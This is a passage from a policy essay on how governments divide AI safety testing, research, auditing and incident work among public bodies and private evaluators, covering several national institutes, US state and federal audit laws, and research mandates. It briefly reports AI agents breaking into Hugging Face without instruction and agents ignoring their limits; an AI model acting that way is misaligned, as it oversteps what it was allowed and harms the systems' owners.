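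This approach is slow. The project will run alongside three others between 2027 and 2030, and by the time the results arrive, businesses may be using very different AI systems. The trials will be more useful if they test kinds of help that don't depend on a particular product, such as training or advice. Think tanks can publish rougher findings within months, which a ministry may need if it has to decide before the trials finish.

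## How other governments share the work with private bodies

Most governments have much less money for AI safety than Britain, and few have frontier developers of their own to test, so they have good reason to use people outside the civil service. Some fund universities and research charities, or contract for technical help. Another approach, so far mainly American, is to leave evaluation to private bodies while the state decides who may evaluate, which companies must be evaluated and what happens after a bad result.

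### Institutes that hand out research

Canada's AI Safety Institute splits its research between a state body and a charity. The federal government announced the institute in November 2024 and placed it in the innovation ministry, with C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, less than a tenth of AISI's budget. The National Research Council, a state research organisation, works on questions that the government sets, including some on cybersecurity. CIFAR, a research charity that links scientists at different universities, runs a C$27 million programme in which the scientists propose the projects.

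This is close to what Aghion and colleagues' model recommends, in which officials direct the work they need soon and researchers are free to choose the rest. CIFAR's researchers have still taken on public-sector problems. One of its first larger projects aims to help courts deal with AI-generated evidence, which judges already have to rule on. Canada's budget of C$10 million a year suits research better than frontier testing, because it wouldn't pay for many expert testers and the computing power they need.

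India delegates even more of the work to outside bodies. Its safety institute, announced in January 2025, is the hub of a network whose other members are universities and private partners. The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that sets themes and selects projects. The mission had already chosen eight projects in 2024, on subjects such as bias in healthcare and tools for auditing algorithms. Its original budget allotted about 205 million rupees ($2.5 million), or 0.2% of the total, to "safe and trusted AI" over five years. That can pay for useful tools, but not for a permanent team that tests frontier models.

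Singapore's national AI safety institute is part of a university. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University opened in 2022 with S$50 million of public money, and the government designated it as the institute two years later. The centre does research, develops tests and trains researchers. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a state regulator, still writes guidance and advises the government.

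Singapore's AI safety institute led a joint exercise in which several countries tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in languages other than English. A developer in California has little commercial reason to look hard for that problem, and because the models were openly available, the testers didn't need a developer's permission to look for it.

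Singapore also uses private testers. In 2025 the regulator and a foundation it had set up matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms examined systems used in places such as hospitals, which partly addressed the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about testing models in isolation. The scheme doesn't help much with dangers that appear only in the most capable unreleased models.

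### Work that stays inside the state

France already had public laboratories with the right skills, so in January 2025 it linked four bodies in a network called INESIA without creating a new legal entity. The members are the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the product-testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer the network.

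The French state thus keeps testing, research and advice in-house, though Inria's scientists often work with universities. ANSSI already responds to serious cyber attacks, so it is an obvious candidate to investigate a break-in by an AI agent. INESIA could start quickly because it did not need to find premises or set a new pay scale. But each member has its own director and other duties, so the network may struggle when two members want their best people to work on something else. French teams have taken part in joint international tests, a modest but real result for a body that cost little to create.

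Australia chose to set up a new institute inside its industry department. The government announced it in November 2025 and committed A$29.9 million. Its job is to monitor and test advanced AI, share what it learns, and advise ministers and regulators. Existing regulators keep their powers over privacy, consumer protection and other subjects. The institute only began work in 2026, so it has little record to judge yet.

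### A regulator that buys expertise

The European Union's AI Office combines jobs that most governments separate. The office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Developers of the riskiest models must also report serious incidents to the office.

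In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help. Five of the six lots covered risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, manipulation and wider social harms. The sixth was for software to test AI agents. The contractors supply methods and evidence, while the Commission keeps the power to obtain access, investigate and punish. METR's work for the AI Office shows that a private evaluator can serve a regulator without becoming part of it.

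This division avoids one weakness of AISI and the American centre, which is that companies can decline to cooperate with them. It still depends on the buyer's skill, and a contract signed in 2025 may describe dangers that look dated by the time the work is finished. The office also needs to know which bidders work for the developers it supervises.

The table uses the amounts that governments announced at the start, some of which may have changed.

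| | Host and money | What the state keeps | What it hands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Innovation ministry; C$50m over five years | Advice and research on questions officials set | Research that scientists propose, through CIFAR |
| India | IndiaAI Mission; about $2.5m over five years for all safety work | Choice of themes and projects, advice | Research and tools, to universities and private partners |
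| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University; S$50m for the host centre | Guidance and advice | Research, test development and training; some tests of applications to firms |
| France | Four state bodies; no separate sum at launch | Testing, research, advice, response to cyber incidents | Little, apart from academic partnerships |
| Australia | Industry department; A$29.9m | Testing, monitoring, advice | No large programme at launch |
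| EU | European Commission; about €9m for outside help | Enforcement, compulsory access, incident reports | Test methods and technical evidence |

None of the six governments has made a private body responsible for investigating incidents. They delegate research most readily, and its results are also the easiest to share and the easiest for other scientists to check.

### Licensed private regulators

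A government can also give private bodies an official role in oversight. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the best-known version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They start from a dilemma. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI and can't revise them fast enough, but companies that write their own rules answer to nobody the public elected. Their proposal has five steps:

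1. The government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, without prescribing how to achieve it.
2. Private organisations, which may be companies or non-profits, apply for licences as regulators. Each has to show that its methods would produce the result.
3. The law makes AI companies buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but lets them choose which one and switch later.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements for its clients, checks them and charges a fee.
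5. The government monitors how well each regulator's clients do, and suspends or withdraws the licence of one that lets them fall short.

Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete to find cheaper and better ways to keep AI safe. One might build software that monitors a model continuously, while another might rely on inspectors. The government would need enough expertise to judge the results, which may be easier than designing every test itself. Clark's company would be one of the regulators' clients, so he has an interest in the outcome, though it isn't clear whether a stricter or weaker version of the scheme would serve that interest.

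The choice in step three is also the main weakness, because a developer may pick the most lenient regulator instead of the most efficient one. Suppose, as an invented example, that a month's delay to a new model costs its developer $100 million, and that a strict regulator has a 20% chance of finding a problem that causes such a delay, while a lax one has a 5% chance. The strict regulator would then cost the developer $15 million more on average, before any fees, so it could lose the client even if it charged nothing.

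Supporters reply that the government would withdraw the lax regulator's licence. This could work for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for careless oversight to show up in the statistics. It is much harder for rare catastrophes. If good oversight keeps the yearly chance of a disaster at 1% and lax oversight lets it rise to 3%, the good regulator has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one, and the lax regulator has an 86% chance. The government would therefore learn very little from a clean record about whether a regulator is lax.

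Paying private regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can also fail. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which companies and private regulators adjust their behaviour according to what has worked. Companies learn how much effort regulators are making and behave just well enough to avoid being caught, which leaves regulators with few bounties to collect and little reason to improve. In the model, it works better to pay regulators by default and withhold the payment when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This requires a government that can find what regulators miss.

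A state could remove the developer's choice of regulator by assigning regulators and paying them centrally, as in Gujarat, but this would also remove much of the market competition that Hadfield and Clark value.

### California starts with the evaluators

Two California laws completed their passage on 9 September 2026. They say more about what evaluators must do than about what developers must do.

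SB 813 (enacted text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". These are AI auditors that the agency designates as having shown expertise in assessing risk. Designation depends on an auditor's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the company it assesses. The agency must also have procedures for suspending an organisation, for example after a lapse in the organisation's own cybersecurity.

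Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but those that do may pay market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The organisation must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods, its funding and any changes to its application, but the law doesn't require it to give them its findings about a client. If someone sues the developer over harm caused by an AI system, the court can treat an audit that met an identified standard as relevant, though not conclusive. This gives careful companies a reason to volunteer, but companies that expect to fail can still avoid an audit.

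According to the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write both minimum and more advanced safety standards. The final law instead relies on an existing agency, which has to build up the expertise to judge AI auditors.

The companion law, AB 1405, works more like a trade register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without registering. SB 813 defines such audits as checks on controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register or refer it to the attorney general. The law also protects whistleblowers who work for auditors.

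Lawmakers weakened one rule before passing the law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing an audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. It still forbids audits by anyone with a relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but an auditor who hopes to join the client soon after the audit may have a reason to be lenient without having broken any rule.

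### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Another law firm, Latham & Watkins, calls the audit requirement the law's most significant departure from the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

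The developer chooses the auditor, which must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology supplier, the auditor also can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

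The audit has a narrow scope. The law, as quoted by DLA Piper (2026), requires an audit of compliance with its section on developers' safety frameworks. The auditor reports whether the company complied and recommends improvements. This would catch a company that promised to test for biological dangers and then didn't. Because developers write their own frameworks, the audit is much less likely to catch a company whose promises were too weak from the start.

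Even so, a compliance audit is easier to re-check than open-ended probing, because a second auditor can compare the same promises with the same records. But Illinois relies on developers to pick a good auditor.

### The proposed federal law

The most complete American scheme, the FRONTIER Act, is still a bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. It was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

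The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two layers of private checking. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models they use only internally. This would cover the gap in the Illinois audit and the months of internal use that worried AISI.

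A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these verifiers. Applicants would have to describe their methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. Accenture might find it difficult to show independence, given its joint business with Anthropic. METR has a stronger case, though officials would have to decide whether its free use of developers' models counts against it.

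The verifier could ask for access to unredacted records, staff and systems, a far stronger position than evaluators have under OpenAI's current contracts. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so officials would see its conclusions before the developer could dispute them. METR's Hugging Face report lacked this important protection. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to fix any problems, and the verifier would then have a week to give its opinion of the plan. The public would get a redacted version within 30 days of the developer receiving the report.

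Several clauses guard against lenient verifiers. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings, roughly as the engineering colleges rechecked the Gujarat auditors' work. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had checked turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This resembles the incentive Bova and colleagues prefer, because it penalises a verifier for missing a danger but not for having a reckless client.

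The bill doesn't specify who pays the verifier, but presumably the developer would, because it does the hiring. For the separate compliance audit, the bill expressly allows the developer to pay but forbids fees that depend on the result. A flat fee is better than one that rewards a favourable result, but the auditor still has an incentive to please the developer so that it is hired again the next year.

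Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, is only partly right that the bill would create a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some immunity, few organisations might take the job, because one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But with this much immunity, a merely careless verifier would risk little beyond losing its licence.

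The standard is also awkward because a developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this could let a model with a very large risk pass if it were profitable or useful enough, and a private verifier would have to decide how much benefit justifies how many possible deaths. Hadfield and Clark leave that kind of decision to government. Commerce could, and probably should, narrow the verifier's discretion through its rules on minimum requirements.

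### After a bad federal report

The verification section requires the developer to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but an adverse finding wouldn't automatically stop a model. The section doesn't itself require the developer to carry out the recommendations, so Commerce's rules would have to specify when corrective action becomes mandatory. Each breach of the section could cost $1 million a day. That is about a fifth of daily revenue for a company that only just qualifies as one of the largest developers, but it might matter much less to the biggest companies.

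If the verifier believes a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) explains that the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

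These rules would be more predictable than the administration's improvised restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in summer 2026, but politics could still influence decisions. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, and could issue or refuse an emergency order against that official's advice. A Secretary who wanted to protect a developer could therefore refuse to act, although Congress would receive regular reports on how the power was used.

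The supply of verifiers is another problem. The duty to hire one begins up to a year after Commerce first licenses a verifier with room for a client, so it never begins if no organisation qualifies. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to report every year on how many verifiers exist and how independent they are. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes that it uses the greater capacity of the industry's specialists, but that capacity currently looks limited, given METR's size.

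The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reports. Trahan's office says the Illinois law is one of the targets. This makes the bill harder to pass. Republican Chip Roy called overriding state laws a "non-starter" when an earlier draft came out in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That draft would have had CAISI license the verifiers. Until Congress decides whether to override state laws, Illinois has the firmer timetable.

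### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also promises independent checks. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

Companies in the US AI accord agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet and develop standards among themselves.

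A board committee can be useful because it may learn of a danger that managers would rather keep quiet. But directors owe their duties to the company, and the accord gives neither the government nor the public a right to the report. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, a company that ignored its auditor would face at most embarrassment if people found out.

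The table compares the American arrangements. "Not specified" means that the main provisions leave the point open.

| | Who approves the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the report | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law, voluntary for developers) | State agency | The company may, at market rates | No duty to give the state the findings | Nothing automatic; a court may consider the audit |
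| California AB 1405 (law, registration from 2029) | State agency registers auditors | Not specified | The audited company | No set consequence for the company; the law punishes auditors' misconduct |
| Illinois SB 315 (law, audits from 2028) | Developer chooses, within rules on competence and independence | Presumably the developer | State officials; the public sees a redacted version | Recommendations; possible fines for breaking the law |
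| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Developer chooses, within similar rules | The developer may | The developer; officials and the public see a redacted version | Recommendations; possible fines for breaking the law |
| FRONTIER Act, verification (bill) | Commerce licenses; developer chooses among licensees | Not specified | Commerce and the developer together; the public sees a redacted version | Developer must respond; emergency order if the danger is imminent |
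| White House Accord (voluntary pact) | The company | Not specified | A committee of the company's board | The company is to fix the problem |

All of these schemes let the company choose its evaluator. The federal verification scheme does the most to limit the harm this can cause, by screening the candidates and letting officials order a second evaluation. Both safeguards need a capable public team, although the scheme's supporters sometimes present licensing as a way for the government to manage without much expertise of its own.

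### What smaller countries can borrow

A country of five or twenty-five million people can't match AISI's budget, and its laws may have little influence on an American developer, but it can still gain a lot from partners. Britain and Australia signed an agreement in Canberra on 25 May 2026 under which their institutes will share information about frontier models' capabilities, compare evaluation methods and exchange research findings. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the agreement also makes staff exchanges possible.

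Staff exchanges may turn out to be the most valuable part. An Australian who spends six months on AISI's cyber tests learns which results to distrust, which published reports rarely explain well. Back home, she can use that judgement to help her government buy advice from private firms. Exchanges cost little, though a young institute may find it hard to spare one of its few experienced people.

Access through a partner institute is less dependable. The announcement covers sharing information and research, not unreleased models, and AISI can only pass on what developers and the American government let it see. When the White House had new models withheld from AISI in September 2026, a partner that relied on Britain for early warnings would have had to wait as well. Links with several institutes help only if those institutes don't all depend on permission from the same companies.

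Other governments can also use some of AISI's work without a special agreement. AISI gives away its testing software, which anyone can use on open-weight models. It also shares its practices with other countries through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network lets a small institute contribute work on one subject it knows well, as Singapore does with languages, instead of repeating every general test. A partner should still repeat some of AISI's tests from time to time, because a mistake in an AISI report could otherwise mislead both governments.

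Smaller countries could also use other jurisdictions' laws. Once Illinois developers start publishing audit reports in 2028, any government could ask to see them before buying a model, and could require full copies as a condition of large contracts. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept, where practicable, audits done for substantially similar requirements elsewhere. A small country could adopt the same rule and avoid the cost of a separate audit system, provided it has someone who can judge whether a foreign audit covers what it needs to know.

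Countries can't leave all AI safety work to foreign institutes. British testers won't check how a model handles an Aboriginal language or an Australian benefits claim unless Australians ask them to, and they may not have the data to do it well. A hospital or power company hit by an AI agent also needs someone in its own country to call. A small country would probably do better to invest in a few public experts who can test local uses, question contractors and coordinate incident response than in a small AISI.

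## How to write a research mandate for a national body

A good research mandate settles likely disputes in advance. It gives the body a legal basis, names the public bodies that will use its research, and defines what the body should and shouldn't study. It also covers access to AI models, the right to publish, outside money, the length of funding, and who can review or close the body. Few national AI bodies have all of this in writing. At the Alan Turing Institute, staff, funders and ministers have disagreed for years about what the institute is for.

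### The Alan Turing Institute

David Cameron's government set up the Alan Turing Institute in 2015 as a national institute for data science, and its remit expanded to include AI two years later, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. Its research has focused mainly on the environment, health and national security. Almost any good AI project could fit under one of those headings, and by April 2025 the institute had 104 projects.

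The early criticism was about management more than subject matter. In 2024 a panel reviewing the Alan Turing Institute for its funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, saw clear value in the work and recommended five more years of funding (EPSRC, 2024). But the panel called the institute's governance a "hindrance", according to *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (Times Higher Education, 2024). More than a dozen universities back the institute. At the end of that year 93 staff signed a letter expressing no confidence in the leadership. Jean Innes, the chief executive, wanted to concentrate on a few practical problems, and in April 2025 the chief scientist said that only 22 of the institute's projects would go forward.

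In July 2025, technology secretary Peter Kyle wrote to the chair of the Alan Turing Institute, Douglas Gurr. He wanted the institute to prioritise defence, national security and "sovereign capabilities" (roughly, AI that Britain controls itself). He also suggested changing the leadership team, and said that further government investment would depend on results. The institute is a charity, so a minister can't give it orders, but most of its money is public, and the letter made it fairly clear that refusing would put that money at risk.

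Computer Weekly credits the letter with a transformation in which the institute removed 78 projects from its portfolio. The letter can't be the whole explanation, because the chief scientist had announced cuts of about that size three months earlier.

The institute agreed in August to "step up" its defence work. But Innes and Gurr also promised to continue work on the environment and healthcare where it could support "the government's missions and the interests of our philanthropic and private funders", Times Higher Education reported in *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). The institute must therefore serve at least the government, philanthropic funders and private funders, with no rule for choosing between them.

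Staff got mixed messages too. After Innes resigned, managers reportedly told a staff meeting that health and environment work might continue on non-government money, then said the institute had to focus on the government's priorities. Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* adds that ministers kept calling the Turing independent. The programme the institute launched that October covered both defence and environmental work. The institute hired a former air commodore, Blythe Crawford, to advise the board on defence, and Horton reports that it also planned faster forecasts of weather, oceans and sea ice.

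UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funder that includes EPSRC, commissioned another review, which found in 2026 that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* lists the panel's recommendations, including a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core" and a return of external scientific advice. UKRI wanted a plan with success criteria by September. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that by 30 November a review had found "positive progress" on value for money.

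The institute may have had real failings, but the 2024 and 2026 panels also seem to have judged it by different standards. Environmental research that counted as a success under the old aims could count as poorly aligned with the new ones.

The new mission isn't very narrow either. George Williamson, the new chief executive, argues that Britain needs AI that foreign suppliers can't switch off (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*). He also treats climate problems as part of national security and wants to work on farming, weather and disinformation, according to UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI*. Each of these can plausibly count as resilience, but so could most of the projects the institute dropped.

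### The Haldane principle

Under the Haldane principle in British research policy, ministers set broad priorities and researchers choose the projects. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017 requires ministers to have regard to the principle when they fund or direct UKRI. In the act, the principle is that decisions on individual proposals are best made after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example through peer review.

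The principle prevents a minister from giving a grant to a friend's laboratory or cancelling a study that might embarrass the government. Kyle's letter probably stayed within it, since he chose a field and left the projects to the institute. But at a small institute, the choice of field also determines most of the projects.

Ministers can also change a great deal through the size of each budget heading, even where peer review decides individual grants. UKRI, which spends about £8 billion a year, described its recent reform as the most significant change in how it allocates funding since its creation, with "a sharper alignment with societal and government priorities" (Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas*). During the change it suspended several large grant schemes, including one for quantum technologies, energy and manufacturing, according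 to the University of Cambridge's *UKRI overhauls funding model*.

The risk for government is that nobody will propose the study a ministry needs, such as one on how reliable the benefits department's data is. The principle therefore suits basic research best, as Aghion and colleagues' model would suggest. One part of it is worth keeping for the other tasks too: a minister should be able to request an investigation but not stop one.

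### Three proposals for the US centre

Unlike the Turing, the American federal testing centre had a fairly clear purpose from the start, but no statute protects it, and in 2026 officials changed its leaders and what it could publish. Three proposals would make its position more secure.

The most modest proposal is Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* (2025), which asked Congress to authorise the centre permanently and pay for nonpartisan technical staff. Testing would remain voluntary. The paper's model is NIST's facial recognition testing, in which companies submit their algorithms and NIST ranks them by how accurately they identify people of different ages, sexes and racial backgrounds. Buyers find the rankings useful, so a company with a good algorithm has good reason to take part. AI developers have less reason to volunteer for tests that might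 show their models are unusually good at attacking computer networks.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo, proposes a much larger version. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, compared with the centre's $10 million, and would employ 80–150 technical staff. Part of the money would pay for a computing facility with no connection to outside networks. It would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models, but they would have to be safe from theft by foreign states. Without this facility, the memo argues, the centre couldn't safely host a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and some tests would be impossible.

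The memo would also by law make the director the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the power to put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. The centre had no such standing during the disputes of summer 2026. But the memo doesn't give the director a fixed term, so a president who disliked the warnings could replace the director.

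In June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposed that Congress make the centre permanent and place its director directly under the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. Once the centre had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model, and developers would have to disclose the findings and how they responded. The centre would also certify private assessors to periodically examine developers' internal use of AI, including how far it had sped up AI research.

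OpenAI would be one of the companies tested, and some of the plan's terms favour it. If the centre missed a legal deadline for any reason, including a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty. This would give developers a reason to prefer a slightly understaffed centre. A developer could also use up the time by answering questions slowly, so the deadline should be counted from when the testers have everything they asked for. The plan would also override state laws on the same risks.

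Other terms, such as compulsory tests, yearly audits and a rejection of blanket protection from liability, go against OpenAI's immediate interests. The plan should be judged clause by clause, and the deadline most needs rewriting.

### Research centres with a single sponsor

The United States has long used federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs), which are somewhere between government laboratories and contractors. A private body, often a university or non-profit, runs each centre for a government agency, as MIT does with Lincoln Laboratory. The sponsoring agreement states the centre's purpose and restricts its work for anyone else. Federal purchasing rules have traditionally limited each agreement to five years, made the sponsor review its need for the centre before renewing, and required terms for an orderly closure.

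The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, proposes using these centres to check the classified testing process that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Under that order, the NSA's director both sets the standard for a dangerous model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint existing centres as assessors and leave the final decision to cleared officials. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and because their agreements restrict outside work, they don't depend on developers' money.

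This solves the funding problem better than most schemes for private evaluators do. It also lets the state use experts who would not accept a civil service salary. A written purpose and regular reviews limit how far their research can drift.

The drawback is that the centre depends on its sponsor. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so assessors funded by that department's contracts would be checking one of its own agencies. They might be more cautious in assessing the NSA than in assessing OpenAI. The restriction on outside work also prevents a centre's experts from helping other public bodies that need them, unless the sponsor agrees, and a five-yearly review can become a formality once the sponsor has no other supplier. A centre that reported to two agencies, or to Congress as well as its sponsor, would be harder for any one of them to silence.

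### The clauses

No single text covers everything a national body needs. For each clause, the table gives one text that includes it and one that leaves it out. Some of these texts are proposals or letters, because governments often define these bodies in letters.

| Clause | Text that has it | Text that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The EU's AI Act, for the AI Office | Kyle's February 2025 letter to Parliament about AISI |
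| Named public users | Federation of American Scientists' memo: the president and the National Security Council | UKRI's recommendations for the Turing, which mention "key stakeholders" |
| Questions in and out | Kyle's letter, which excludes bias and freedom of speech | The Turing's reply of August 2025, which excludes no subject |
| Access to models | The US centre's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Brookings quotes | Kyle's letter, which tells AISI to test models "open or closed" but gives it no right to obtain them |
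| Right to publish | METR's agreement with Anthropic | Federation of American Scientists' memo, which provides for reports to the president and Congress |
| Outside money | METR's rule against donations from frontier developers | Federation of American Scientists' memo, which suggests partnerships with technology companies to offset costs |
| Length of funding | Canada's commitment of C$50 million over five years | Kyle's letter to the Turing, as the BBC reported it |
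| Review and closure | FFRDC sponsoring agreements | Brookings' proposal for permanent authorisation |

A mandate set by statute is harder to change than one set by letter, because a minister can replace a letter without a vote. But a statute that lists particular dangers will soon be out of date. Parliament could put the body's duties and independence in the statute and leave the list of dangers to a public document that ministers update each year.

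Naming a user in the mandate does little unless the mandate also gives that user duties. It could require each ministry it names to send its questions in writing and to reply to the results. The choice of users also affects what gets studied. A centre that reports mainly to the president and the security council will study what worries them, and a benefits agency will have to find its research elsewhere.

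Exclusions are useful when the mandate specifies who will do the excluded work. Kyle did this in his AISI letter, citing the Fairness Innovation Challenge and his department's work on assurance. This partly answers the worry that nobody would be responsible for an unfair benefits system. But a challenge programme can end while the exclusion is still in force.

The American agreements promised the centre access to major new models before and after release, which is clearer than anything on access in the AISI letter. But they still depend on the company's consent, and they tie access to a release, which leaves out models in internal use. A mandate should specify which versions the body can see, how early, and what happens if a developer refuses.

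A mandate that gives the body the right to publish should also set a deadline for publication and name an independent party to settle disputes over secrecy. Under the American plan, the centre was to publish "as appropriate", which left officials free to decide against publishing. Rules on outside funding should cover free computing and model credits as well as cash, and should stop donors from choosing the result or seeing it early. They don't have to forbid every gift, because a health charity that pays for research on AI in hospitals is a much smaller problem than a developer that pays for research on its own model.

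Five years of funding is long enough to hire people who have other offers, provided that someone has committed the money. The Turing's 2024 panel recommended five years, but about 15 months later Kyle raised the possibility of reviewing the institute's longer-term funding.

Finally, funders should agree on what counts as success before they judge a body. The Federation of American Scientists' memo sensibly proposes two separate reviews. Congress's auditor would examine after three years whether the centre is effective, and the National Academies would examine whether its science is sound, since work can easily pass one test and fail the other. Closure terms should say who takes over unfinished investigations and confidential files, because the files may contain several developers' secrets.

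### Risks that nobody listed

A narrow mandate can exclude dangers that its drafters didn't foresee. In March 2025, Brookings wanted the centre to concentrate on "specific, realistic risks" and described worries about out-of-control AI systems with independent agency as science fantasy that distracts policymakers. Sixteen months later, AI agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone instructing them to. The incident was far less serious than the threat to humanity that Brookings was dismissing, but staff under a mandate based on its advice would have had trouble justifying a project on agents that ignore their limits.

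Even a carefully written list will leave something out. If there is a 10% chance each year that a serious danger appears outside the list, the chance of at least one over a five-year mandate is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Yearly updates help, but only after someone has noticed the danger and persuaded a minister that it matters.

A mandate can reserve part of the budget for questions that researchers choose themselves. This applies the Haldane principle, that researchers rather than politicians should decide which research to fund, on a small scale within a directed institute. A scientist who thinks the official list is wrong can spend some months testing that view. If she is right, the body will already have someone who understands the problem when ministers ask about it.

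The size of the reserve is a matter of judgement. At 2%, a small body could afford perhaps one or two people, who might well pick the wrong subjects, while at 40% the ministries that paid for answers would reasonably complain. About 10% seems a fair start for a body whose main job is to serve public users, and a research institute could go higher.

The harder problem is protecting the reserve, because in a busy year managers will be tempted to spend it on the minister's latest request. Labelling the money "fundamental research" offers little protection. In October 2026 the Turing's "Fundamental Research" directorate was advertising for a distinguished scientist in sovereign language modelling (The Alan Turing Institute's *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*), which may be good fundamental research but is also what ministers had asked for. The mandate should therefore forbid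 transfers out of the reserve and let a panel with outside members choose the projects. Some of the panel should come from fields such as medicine or social security, where AI systems affect people who don't follow safety research.

### A worked example

The country in this example and all its numbers are invented. It has 15 million people, no frontier developer, a competent cyber security agency and €20 million a year for AI safety. Its officials rate each of the five tasks by how much it needs secrecy, legal authority, independence from ministers and scarce skills.

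| Task | Secrecy | Legal authority | Independence | Scarce skills | Who does it | € million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | High for some tests | Medium | Medium | High | Public team, plus outside evaluators | 6.0 |
| Basic research | Low | None | High | High | Universities and non-profits, through grants | 4.0 |
| Investigating incidents | High | High | High | High | Public investigators | 3.5 |
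| Advice and standards | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Public team | 3.0 |
| Training | Low | None | Low | Medium | Universities and partner institutes | 1.5 |
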